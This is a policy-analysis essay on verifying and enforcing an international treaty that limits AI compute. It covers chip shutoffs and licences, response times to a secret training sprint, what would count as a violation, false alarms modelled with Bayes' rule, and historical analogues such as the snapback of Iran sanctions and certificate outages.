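The table below puts different outcomes into Gan's equations. The values 1 and 0.6 are Gan's, and the other two are invented. All four rows assume that the response works immediately.

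| What happens if A catches B in time | Value to B | Chance of getting caught needed to deter B | Treaty worthwhile until |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restarts and they race | 1 | 32% | Month 18.9 |
| B's chips stop and A's keep running | 0.6 | 27% | About month 24 |
| B is left with nothing | 0 | 22% | About month 31 |
| B's chips stop briefly, then the treaty resumes | 2 | 58% | Never |

A harsh shutoff makes the treaty last some months longer, but a gentle one shortens it. If A only halted the forbidden work and then let everything go on as before, B would lose nothing by trying it, and only the certainty of being caught would deter B. This is a drawback of the partial shutoff, which is a more credible threat because it does so little harm. A could make up for this by adding another penalty, such as a lasting cut in B's permitted compute.

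Licences that expire slowly would eliminate the gain. With three-month licences, the average delay of 45 days moves the result in the second row back to about month 18, slightly worse than Gan's original result, in which A restarts without delay.

A shutoff would help more with late discoveries. In Gan's model, a discovery is worthless once B has caught up. But if A can still stop B's chips at that point, it can respond until B's AI becomes good enough to defeat the shutoff or B has copied what it needs to somewhere safe. Nobody knows how long that would be.

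### How a year could shrink to a day

Forethought expects far less time than Gan does. It calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

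Kokotajlo's own figure is less extreme than Forethought's. He told 80,000 Hours that if the two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be about a month from it by 2033. By the fivefold rule, that reduction corresponds to roughly 35 times as much compute, compared with Forethought's 100 times.

Differences in how fast chips accumulate explain little of the gap between Gan and Forethought. Gan's compute grows fourfold a year, and in the Plan A figures it grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. But Gan's treaty lasts three years, while Forethought's compute has been growing for ten years by 2040.

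Copying supplies 81% of B's initial progress in Gan's main example, and extra chips don't speed it up. Gan also calculates how long a secret programme that doesn't copy would need to make what is normally a year's progress. After two years of compute growth, it would need 3.9 months, compared with 5.74 months for the follower that copies.

The rest of the gap comes from how much faster research goes with more compute. Ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast in Gan's model and five times as fast in Forethought's. This sounds like a small disagreement, but it compounds:

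| Growth in compute | Time to repeat a year's progress, by Gan's formula without copying | By Forethought's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (two years in Gan's model) | 117 days | 53 days |
| 100-fold (2033 in Plan A) | 50 days | 15 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040 in Plan A) | 5 days | 14 hours |

So even Gan's formula leaves only days once compute has grown as much as Plan A allows.

Gan also measures only the time B takes to reach the level at which A paused, while Forethought measures the time a defector takes to reach superintelligence. A government that thought B could do little harm just by catching up would have more time to respond than Gan's catch-up times suggest.

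The shortest figures are probably too short. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that compute isn't the only input to research and that some steps have to happen one after another. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. Suppose 5% of a year's work, about 18 days, is waiting that can't be shortened. The explosion would still take nearly 19 days with a 625-fold speed-up of everything else, and 32 days with a 25-fold speed-up. If the share were 1%, the 2040 explosion would take about four days. Very capable AI might find ways around some of the waiting, but it would have to do so without first testing most of its ideas. For the 2030s, an estimate of weeks seems easier to defend than one of hours, but designing a treaty that relies on having weeks would be a considerable risk.

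### Detecting, deciding and denying

Suppose B starts Forethought's two-week sprint in 2033. A's monitors take three days to notice it, and A's leaders take three more to agree on what is happening. B's chips have one-month licences, with an average of 15 days left by then. B would get the equivalent of 21 days of computing from its whole fleet, and the sprint needs 14. Because the licences expire gradually, B would finish around day 16 with about two-thirds of its chips still working.

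With daily continue messages, the average wait falls from 15 days to half a day. B gets 6.5 days of computing and stops less than halfway through.

| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Average wait for chips to stop | Total | Stops a two-week sprint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month licences | 3 days | 3 days | 45 days | 51 days | No |
| One-month licences | 3 days | 3 days | 15 days | 21 days | No |
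| Daily continue messages | 3 days | 3 days | 12 hours | 6.5 days | Yes |
| Daily messages, but monthly inspections | Up to 30 days | 3 days | 12 hours | Up to 33.5 days | Not if B starts just after a visit |

Moving from daily to hourly messages would save less than 12 hours and make accidental stoppages more likely. With daily messages, almost all the delay comes from the monitors and politicians.

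Kokotajlo cited the problem in the last row as an argument against periodic audits. He told 80,000 Hours that once the auditor has left, a company's staff know they have a whole month before the next visit. He wants research to be continuously visible to outsiders instead. A notice period for leaving the treaty wouldn't help here, since a country that planned to sprint in secret wouldn't give notice.

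Leaders may also need more than three days to decide. One critic of Plan A complained that it has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, so the two presidents would be left to bargain and threaten. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and thought that openness plus MACD would still be much better than the present situation, even if countries otherwise improvised case by case. Nuclear planners have allowed leaders only minutes to decide, but the critic also pointed out that radar gives a clear sign of a missile launch, while the sign of an AI breakout might be a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one had probably begun.

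With daily messages and three days for detection, A's leaders could argue for up to ten days and still stop B just before it finished. Waiting that long would be unwise, because B could copy its new models to safety in the meantime.

If the explosion took 14 hours, even hourly messages would leave a total of about 13 and a half hours to detect it and decide how to respond. A cabinet might manage that if the evidence were clear and everyone were awake. Otherwise, A would have to let a machine decide or prevent so much compute from accumulating in the first place.

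### How much delay would denial buy?

After a shutoff, B could continue its programme with whatever chips it can still use, and build more. By Forethought's rule, a shutoff that stops 90% of B's compute makes a sprint five times as slow, so two weeks of work would take ten. Stretching the sprint back to a year would require stopping 99%. Even a small share of compute held in reserve or secretly freed would therefore shorten the delay considerably. If B had completed 6.5 days of its two-week sprint when the shutoff took effect, and kept a tenth of its chips, it would need about five more weeks to finish.

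A quantitative model of missile strikes on AI data centres covers a longer period. It starts with how much "effective compute" (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) a country would need to train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. It then projects the growth of American and Chinese compute, with algorithms improving faster when researchers have more chips for experiments. A simulated strike removes some compute, and the delay is the extra time the country takes to reach the target. The simulations vary how much the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip factories, and whether it keeps attacking.

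Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing compute delays it very little, because each year's new chips outnumber the last year's and the country soon replaces what it lost. Destroying chip factories produces a peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attacker does it early, before most of the chips have been made and before there is much evidence that the danger is real. The longest delay comes from striking both existing compute and factories, then destroying 90% of new compute every month. An attack in the last year before superintelligence doesn't delay the country by more than three years in any of the scenarios. Across all the cases, the model's results suggest treating strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years.

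The victim can also shorten the delay by concentrating its surviving chips in one project. In the simulations, the government gives 90% of them to its leading laboratory, which uses them all for research, and this nearly cancels the effect of the combined strike on data centres and factories. Suppose the leading laboratory had a quarter of B's compute before the attack and used half of that for research, or 12.5% of the national total. If the attack destroys 80% of B's chips and the laboratory gets 90% of the rest, its research compute rises to 18% of the original total, so the attack speeds up B's most dangerous project.

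The same thing could happen after a chip shutoff that left B with a fifth of its compute. In other respects, a shutoff should work better than missiles, which would have to hit several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power. It would also keep working against any new chips that contained it, much like the sustained attacks in the model. But B would presumably start making chips without the shutoff.

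A country with enough chips might rebuild quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI on how fast companies can build data centres for the most advanced AI. The fastest build so far took about four months. The fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, should take 12 months. The same figures apply to a country that never joined the treaty and whose chips never had a shutoff. Over a few years, then, A's success would depend less on the speed of its shutoff than on whether it could keep B from making or buying unrestricted chips.

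How useful the delay is also depends on how A obtained it. If A destroyed B's data centres with missiles, B would probably hide and harden the next ones, put them under military control, and take fewer precautions with the AI it built there. If A had only let B's licences lapse, it could offer to renew them in return for inspections, which would give B a reason to negotiate.

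## What would count as a violation?

Whether B's odd electricity readings or unresponsive chips violate the treaty depends on the rules its drafters wrote years earlier on what B must report, how soon, and who judges B's explanation.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is one detailed attempt at such rules. It accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft calls its numbers guesses, but they are specific enough to test on hard cases. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires each party to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. If A raises a concern, B has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If A still isn't satisfied, a 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and B must open the site within 24 hours.

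In some hard cases, A can't find the chips or see inside the building. In others, it can see the work but can't tell whether the treaty forbids it, or it can see a clear breach but can't tell who ordered it. The times below are rough estimates that assume B cooperates.

| Case | Points to an accident or honest mistake | Points to cheating | Time to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reported lost | Wreckage, shipping records | The chips turn up in use elsewhere | Days if broken, months if lost in transit |
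| Refused inspection | B offers another route or date | B refuses every alternative | Up to a week |
| Undeclared site | Few chips, ordinary power supply | Hidden cooling, links to other sites | Days once inspectors are inside |
| Training run near the limit | Crash logs that match repeated work | Missing logs, one run split in two | Days to weeks |
| Better algorithms | B has complied | None | Not applicable |
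| Research into defeating the shutoff | B reports the flaws it finds | B hides them or tries them on working chips | Months |
| Rogue company | B stops the run and reports it | Officials supplied the chips or power | Hours to see it stop, months to learn who knew |

### Chips that go missing

Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could let some of its chips "go missing" and move them to a secret data centre. The excuse is believable only because some chips really do disappear. Suppose B has a million chips and loses 0.1% of them a year. If the losses are independent, annual losses will usually fall between about 940 and 1,060, so B could hide a few dozen diverted chips. Real losses are more clustered because one lorry can carry thousands of chips, so B could blame a much larger diversion on a lost shipment.

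Good records would limit the excuses a violator could make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log when they were switched off, and that owners send failed ones to a trusted facility for destruction. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it no longer exists. Location checks would also help because they can show which chips smugglers have taken, according to the think tank CNAS (2025). Tampering with the check would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* But a bad network connection would widen the range too, so that sign is also ambiguous.

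A may not need to find out what happened to the missing chips. Aarne and Petrie propose refusing operating licences for those chips alone, which would shut down B's secret data centre if B is lying and would do B no harm if it is telling the truth, because it no longer has the chips. An honest government therefore has good reason to offer the serial numbers before anyone asks, and a refusal to share them would be some evidence that B is lying.

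Refusing to sign licences works as a remedy for A only if nobody else, including B, can license the chips. Licences already issued would also have to expire, which could take three months. Any chips that B has freed from the shutoff will keep working without a licence. The remedy would restore A's confidence only if A still trusted the shutoff mechanism.

### Closed doors and undeclared sites

B might refuse an inspection because the same building handles its intelligence analysis. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that an inspector who checks how B uses its chips could also learn how quickly it can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. B's counteroffer is therefore more informative than its refusal. B might admit inspectors but cover some equipment, or object to one inspector and accept another. The draft treaty gives B a say over the inspectors, which it could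 use to stall, so the parties would need to agree on a list of inspectors in advance.

A day's notice is long enough to wipe a computer and probably to empty a small data centre, but not a large one, especially as the draft lets officials search vehicles leaving the site. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the draft's threshold, so a university could break the treaty by forgetting to declare a server room. A hidden data hall with its own power supply would be much harder to explain as an oversight.

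Without access to a suspected site, it can take years to determine whether a violation occurred. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded only in May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

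Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, partly because several small sites can train one model together. They also expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to work well. An insider might settle a question much faster than satellites could, but a treaty can't guarantee that one will come forward.

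### Work that is hard to classify

At a plausible 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, and the last 10% would take seven hours. B's engineers could cross the limit by accident if a crash forced them to repeat part of the run and they didn't count the repeated work. They could also cross it deliberately and blame a crash.

To check, inspectors could compare the logs with the training code and rerun part of the job. Scher and Thiergart note that this requires a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the cluster's time. A run at the limit takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so a secret second run could fit into any month in which a tenth of that time was unaccounted for.

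The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a mistake such as a miscounted crash would put B in the same legal position as a breakout.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because B can obey the limit and still build something dangerous. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a run at the limit after three years would achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. A would be right to worry even though B hadn't cheated. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's agency can lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the council has to approve the change. Aarne and Petrie are less concerned, since better algorithms also help whoever has the most compute to build defences. This is less reassuring under a treaty that holds everyone to the same limit.

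Models can also gain abilities after training if their owners let them reason for longer. A treaty that counts only training runs could miss these gains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research.

Research into defeating the shutoff is probably the hardest case, because both sides need it. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to receive sample devices and intelligence agencies to earn rewards for successfully attacking the production process. A team that finds a flaw could either report it or keep it for a crisis. A deadline for reporting flaws would make concealment a violation, but A would still have to find out what B's team knew and when.

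If a company in B starts a forbidden run, the draft requires B's government to halt and report it. B can quickly prove its good faith by doing so. But if the run has finished, the company has a file that anyone could have copied, and A still faces the danger even if it believes B's account.

### Are AI projects too hard to watch?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that such confusion could make MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage, fail altogether. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are poor measures of progress. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms. Spies may also have too many laboratories to cover, and progress may come too suddenly for them to report it in time. Spying could also raise tensions,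 since watching a rival's laboratory looks much like stealing from it. So one side might miss a breakout, or sabotage a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, a theory Hendrycks helped originate. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply imprecise standards such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja do name one red line, AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, and they say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence.

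Their first point is fair, but it doesn't show that a government should tie a shutoff to evidence this poor. Vague red lines also work best when a person decides how to respond, because a computer that signs licences can't apply a standard like "reasonable". And months of warning may be too optimistic if compute keeps growing under the treaty, since Forethought's figures imply a two-week sprint by 2033.

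The inspections and chip registers in a compute treaty would give A far better evidence than spying alone, but not certainty, so the parties would still have to agree on how much doubt to accept. Daley describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven.

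Neither number of inspections, three or seven, was based on the science. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a test. Inspecting three at random would have given a 6% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have given a 14% chance. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and done better, but some doubt would have remained with either number. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

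Daley expects the same quarrel over AI, but also expects it to escalate. If B fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, it will show them less. A will then have more doubts and ask for more access, which will make B more afraid. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find a forbidden run in B's records can also find B's military schedule.

### Leaving lawfully

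A state may also want to leave the treaty openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends letting a party withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider suddenly getting enough chips to rival the members. Four months matches the fastest data-centre build so far, so the members would have time to respond. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had shorter notice periods.

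Finke assumes that members can't shut off each other's chips. If they can, the treaty has to specify whether A must keep approving B's chips after B gives notice. Suppose A doesn't have to, and the chips have three-month licences with staggered expiry dates. If A stops approving them on the day of the notice, all of B's chips will stop within three months, a month before B legally leaves the treaty. No government would give notice on those terms, because it would do better to prepare in secret.

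If A must instead keep signing for the full four months, B's chips would run for another 45 days on average after B leaves the treaty and inspections end. Daily continue messages would solve this. A could safely keep approving permitted work during the notice period because it could stop within a day if B began a forbidden run, and approval would end when the inspections did.

If B's chips still need A's signature after B leaves, B loses its AI compute by leaving. If they unlock, B keeps everything it built under the treaty's protection. *If Anyone Builds It* warns of the second outcome in its commentary on *Article VI*, which describes a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. Its draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and few great powers would regard that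 as a right to leave.

The parties can also disagree about whether one of them has left the treaty. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice (Finke mistakenly says six). It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and announced that it would be out the next day. It tested a bomb in 2006. As Finke notes, many members don't recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. In the same dispute under a compute treaty, the parties would disagree about whether A owed B continue messages for one more day or for three more months.

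### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The United Nations has already tried a penalty that takes effect unless someone stops it. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions in return. Any state still participating in the deal could report "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, six earlier resolutions came back into force, a process diplomats called snapback.

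The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost everyone ignored the declaration.

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, made their own report. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. Iran replied that it had exceeded the limits lawfully, in response to the American withdrawal, and that the Europeans had broken their own promises and skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure. Russia and China agreed that the report was invalid.

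On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed on 26 September by the same margin, and the sanctions returned the next evening, New York time. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had expired.

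The default decided the outcome, because the sanctions would return without a vote. Iran's four supporters included two permanent members, either of which could have vetoed new sanctions under the Council's normal rules, but neither could use its veto to stop the old ones from returning. The party that needs a decision has to offer concessions for it, and snapback put Iran in that position. The Europeans offered to delay for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA on terms for resuming inspections, but the Europeans thought this was too little.

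The Europeans' power to use snapback would expire on 18 October, and the process took 30 days, so they had to start by mid-September or lose it. They might have bargained for longer without that deadline. Once they had carried out the threat, they had less to offer, and in November Iran renounced its agreement with the inspectors.

A continue message works like snapback with a daily deadline. Deadlock favours A, unless B can withhold messages too. Finke's proposed treaty would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. If A's power to refuse licences ended with the treaty, A might be tempted to use that power in the final months, much as the Europeans were with snapback.

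Sanctions need governments to enforce them, so states that thought the trigger invalid could keep trading, but a chip without a licence stops whether or not anyone accepts the reason. If the United States had controlled such licences in 2020, the objections of 13 governments would not have kept any chips running. With chip shutoffs, B would have no peaceful way to disregard a bad decision, and would be more likely to respond by stopping A's chips.

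### Lines, lists and judges

A treaty could define violations with bright lines, such as the limit of 10^24 operations. Each side would then know what is forbidden, and no one would have to guess at motives. But bright lines go out of date as algorithms improve, and they treat an honest miscount the same as deliberate cheating. They seem better suited to duties that an innocent B can always perform, such as answering within 36 hours, opening a site or halting a run.

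The treaty could instead list warning signs and treat several together as a violation. This handles ambiguous cases better, but the signs may share a cause. A failed cooling system, for example, could take several thousand chips offline and also raise the power bill, because the remaining equipment would work harder. One fault would then count as two signs. A published list would also show a cheating party what to avoid.

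The third possibility is to have a body decide what counts as a violation. It can weigh excuses and tell a forgotten room from a hidden factory. But a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that any procedure acceptable to either Washington or Beijing would tend to be unacceptable to the other. A body with two members would deadlock, leaving the default in place. With more members, someone else would have the casting vote on whether a great power keeps its computers. The draft treaty lets a state act alone on "credible evidence" of a grave violation, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. This avoids relying entirely on the council but brings back the problem of each side judging the other.

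A deciding body also needs time. Suppose A takes three days to notice something wrong, B uses its five days to explain, the council votes in a day, B opens the site a day later, and the inspectors need two days inside. A then has its answer on day 12. If a sprint takes two weeks, that is just soon enough with daily continue messages but much too late with monthly licences.

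## How often would the alarm be false?

A tripwire can cut off an innocent country in two ways. A's monitors may report a breakout that isn't happening, leading A's leaders to stop B's chips. Or B's chips may stop without anyone in A deciding to stop them, because a signing server has crashed, a key has expired or a clock has run fast. A treaty has to deal with each error separately, because the first calls for better monitoring and the second for more reliable equipment, such as spare servers. The error rates used here are invented, since no one has run a compute treaty, but commercial systems that depend on expiring signatures have a record of accidental stoppages.

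### False reports of cheating

Suppose B has a 0.1% chance of starting a breakout each month. Suppose also that A's monitors catch 95% of breakouts and raise a false alarm in 0.5% of the months when B is innocent. An alarm would usually be false, even though it would seem convincing.

To see why, take 100,000 months. B breaks out in 100 of them, and the monitors catch 95. B is innocent in the other 99,900, and the monitors raise about 500 false alarms. Only 95 of the roughly 595 alarms are genuine, or 16%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

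(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 16%

False alarms outnumber genuine ones because breakouts are so rare. The better a treaty deters cheating, the less believable its alarms become. If the chance of a breakout fell to 0.01% a month, only 2% of alarms would be genuine.

Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^60, or 26%, compared with 6% for a real breakout. B also monitors A, and if its monitors are equally good, there is a 45% chance that at least one side gets a false alarm. More checks make a false alarm more likely. If the 0.5% applied separately to each of 50 data centres, A would have a 22% chance of a false alarm every month. If it applied to a daily check of the whole country, the chance within a year would be 84%. A short response window requires frequent checks, so each check has to be far more accurate.

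How likely a breakout seems after an alarm also depends on how likely A's leaders thought it was beforehand. If they start the month thinking there is a 1% chance of a breakout, an alarm raises their estimate to 66%. If they start at 10%, it rises to 95%. This is reasonable if their initial suspicion is justified, but a trade war or a speech about Taiwan could make them more suspicious without giving them any evidence about B's data centres. Leaders would therefore be most likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis.

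A might even fire on an alarm it thinks is probably false. Early in the treaty, when A has little compute to lose, a 5% chance of disaster could be enough to justify firing. If a breakout would certainly end in disaster, an alarm with a 16% chance of being real is more than enough, although about five out of six such alarms would be false.

Real monitors could do better or worse than these. Scher and Thiergart expect that when a state is trying to hide what its chips are doing, it will be difficult to tell from outside measurements such as power consumption. Temporary access to the code would help by giving monitors correctly labelled examples to learn from. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent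 method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Physical measurement is enough to count chips, but often not to determine what they are computing.

Measuring the monitors' accuracy would also take a long time. After n months without a false alarm, a statistician could be 95% confident only that the true monthly rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take 600 months, or 50 years, without a false alarm. Measuring the 95% detection rate would require staging breakouts.

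### Waiting for a second sensor

A could decide to act only when two independent sensors agree, such as the chips' status reports and a separate reading of the power supply. If each has the error rates above, both raise a false alarm in only 0.0025% of months without a breakout, and the chance that an alarm is genuine rises from 16% to about 97%. But A would miss 10% of breakouts instead of 5%.

This works only if the sensors give false alarms for unrelated reasons, but a failed cooling system could set off both. The table shows what happens when some of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that always sets off both.

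| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Chance that a joint alarm is genuine | Chance of a false joint alarm in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 26% | 14% |
| All | 15% | 26% |

Extra sensors don't fix this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, which would give A several ways to check a suspicion. But if six sensors all had to agree, and a tenth of their false alarms had the same cause, a joint alarm would be genuine about 60% of the time, slightly less often than with two. This is because the shared fault would still set off all six, while at least one would be more likely to miss a real breakout. The systems that interpret the sensor data may also share a fault. If they are copies of one AI model, they will probably make the same mistakes.

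Even with a second sensor, deception can cause a false alarm or hide a real violation. A has promised to act only if both sensors raise the alarm, so someone who wants A to fire has to fool both, while B can cheat without triggering a response by hiding from just one.

### Stoppages that nobody ordered

Suppose three governments sign the messages that keep the chips running, and each independently fails to deliver 1% of the time, perhaps because of a power cut or an expired key. The number of accidental stoppages then depends greatly on how many signatures the chips need.

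| Signatures needed | Calculation | Periods in which the chips stop | With daily messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 − 0.99³ | 3% | About every five weeks |
| Any two | 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ | 0.03% | About every nine years |
| Any one | 0.01³ | 0.0001% | About every 2,700 years |

The any-one rule is the most reliable, but it can't restrain a signatory. Under a mutual veto between two blocs, the chips stop in 2% of periods, which is about once every seven weeks if messages are sent daily. For shutoffs to happen only once in 14 years, each bloc could miss no more than one message in 10,000.

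These figures also assume that the signers don't share equipment. If all three used the same signing software and it failed in 0.1% of periods, the chips would stop about four times as often under the any-two rule and about a thousand times as often under the any-one rule.

A shared fault of this sort shut down much of the British mobile network O2 on 6 December 2018. Ofcom's *O2 network outage* (2019), the UK regulator's report, traces the failure to a security certificate in software from O2's supplier, Ericsson. A certificate is a signed file with an expiry date, and this one expired at 4:30 a.m. The disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix. Ericsson had built the certificate into its software without telling O2 of the risk, and O2's tests weren't designed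 to find such an error. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) adds that networks in several countries had trouble that day because they ran the same two software versions. If governments bought their signing software from one supplier, their systems could fail together in the same way.

Knowing the expiry date doesn't always prevent an outage. Just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, a certificate expired at Mozilla, and most of the 15,000 add-ons for its Firefox browser stopped working. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) says Mozilla expected the expiry and had already generated a replacement, but hadn't foreseen what would happen if the old certificate expired before it was replaced.

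Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* describes the repair. Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once a day, at different times, so engineers first sent out a change that stopped the checks for users whose add-ons still worked. They then needed a new certificate, and an engineer had to drive to the master key, which Mozilla kept offline for security. The fix went out after almost nine hours and took another six to 12 hours to reach most users. Engineers also considered making Firefox check the certificate against an earlier date. Suspending a tripwire's checks or turning back its clock would quickly rescue chips from a false alarm, but a cheating government would want to do the same things.

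Accidents with certificates still happen. *EX1464935* (2026), from Born's Tech and Windows World, reports that some Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email on 31 August 2026, and that error messages suggested an expired certificate. Faulty updates can do similar damage. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. An AI chip that needs regular firmware updates could fail this way too, and all the blocs' chips might fail at once.

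An issuer can also deliberately revoke the certificates of customers who have done nothing wrong. In October 2026 GoDaddy, which issues certificates for websites, revoked 404,607 of them because of policy errors. Ahmed (2026), in *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*, reported that some Gibraltar government sites were affected. One customer told users in a notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), that its certificate hadn't been compromised and that this was "purely a compliance issue". A treaty authority that followed its own rules strictly could likewise revoke a data centre's certificates over a paperwork error.

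A website's owner can usually just install a new certificate, but B would first have to decide whether A had attacked it. Say there is a 1% chance each month that A's signing system fails by accident. If B thinks there is a 0.1% chance that A will cut it off deliberately that month, a stoppage raises B's estimate that A did so to 9%, and B would probably call A. In a tense month, when B already thinks the chance is 10%, the same stoppage raises it to 92%. A's accident has then given B a false alarm, and B can respond by stopping A's chips. If A needs 12 hours to find the fault, as O2 did, it will have no explanation to offer when it first denies an attack.

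### Punishing a country that everyone believes

Better engineering would reduce these errors, but economic theory suggests that an effective treaty might sometimes have to punish honest countries. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price can fall because someone cheated or because demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

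In the model's equilibrium, no firm cheats. Each knows the others have no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they didn't, a firm could secretly sell more next time and expect no price war then either.

In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore start a price war about once a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. Those numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s, so the model has some empirical support.

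By the same logic, A might have to stop B's chips even when it believes B is innocent, because otherwise B would learn that it can explain away any alarm. But the comparison is imperfect, because cartel members in the model can't single out a suspect, whereas A can send inspectors and let licences lapse at one data centre. The firms also all see the same price, while A and B would have different intelligence and might never agree that an alarm had occurred. And a price war ends on schedule, but destroyed chips could not be restored.

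Treaty drafters can choose how sensitive to make the trigger. Suppose B gains 100 from a month of cheating. Because of false alarms, B runs some risk of punishment even when it is honest, so only the extra risk from cheating deters it. The penalty therefore has to be at least 100 divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Breakouts caught | False alarms per month | Penalty needed to deter B | Average monthly loss to an honest B | Chance of a false alarm in five years |
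|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 106 | 5.3 | 95% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 106 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 200 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.005% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.3% |

The most sensitive trigger catches almost every breakout, but an honest B would almost certainly suffer a false alarm within five years. The least sensitive trigger harms an honest B least on average, provided that the penalty is enormous. The economist David Pearce made a related point in 1992, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). He wrote that punishing a wider range of signals less severely is generally less efficient, because a wider range makes it harder to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

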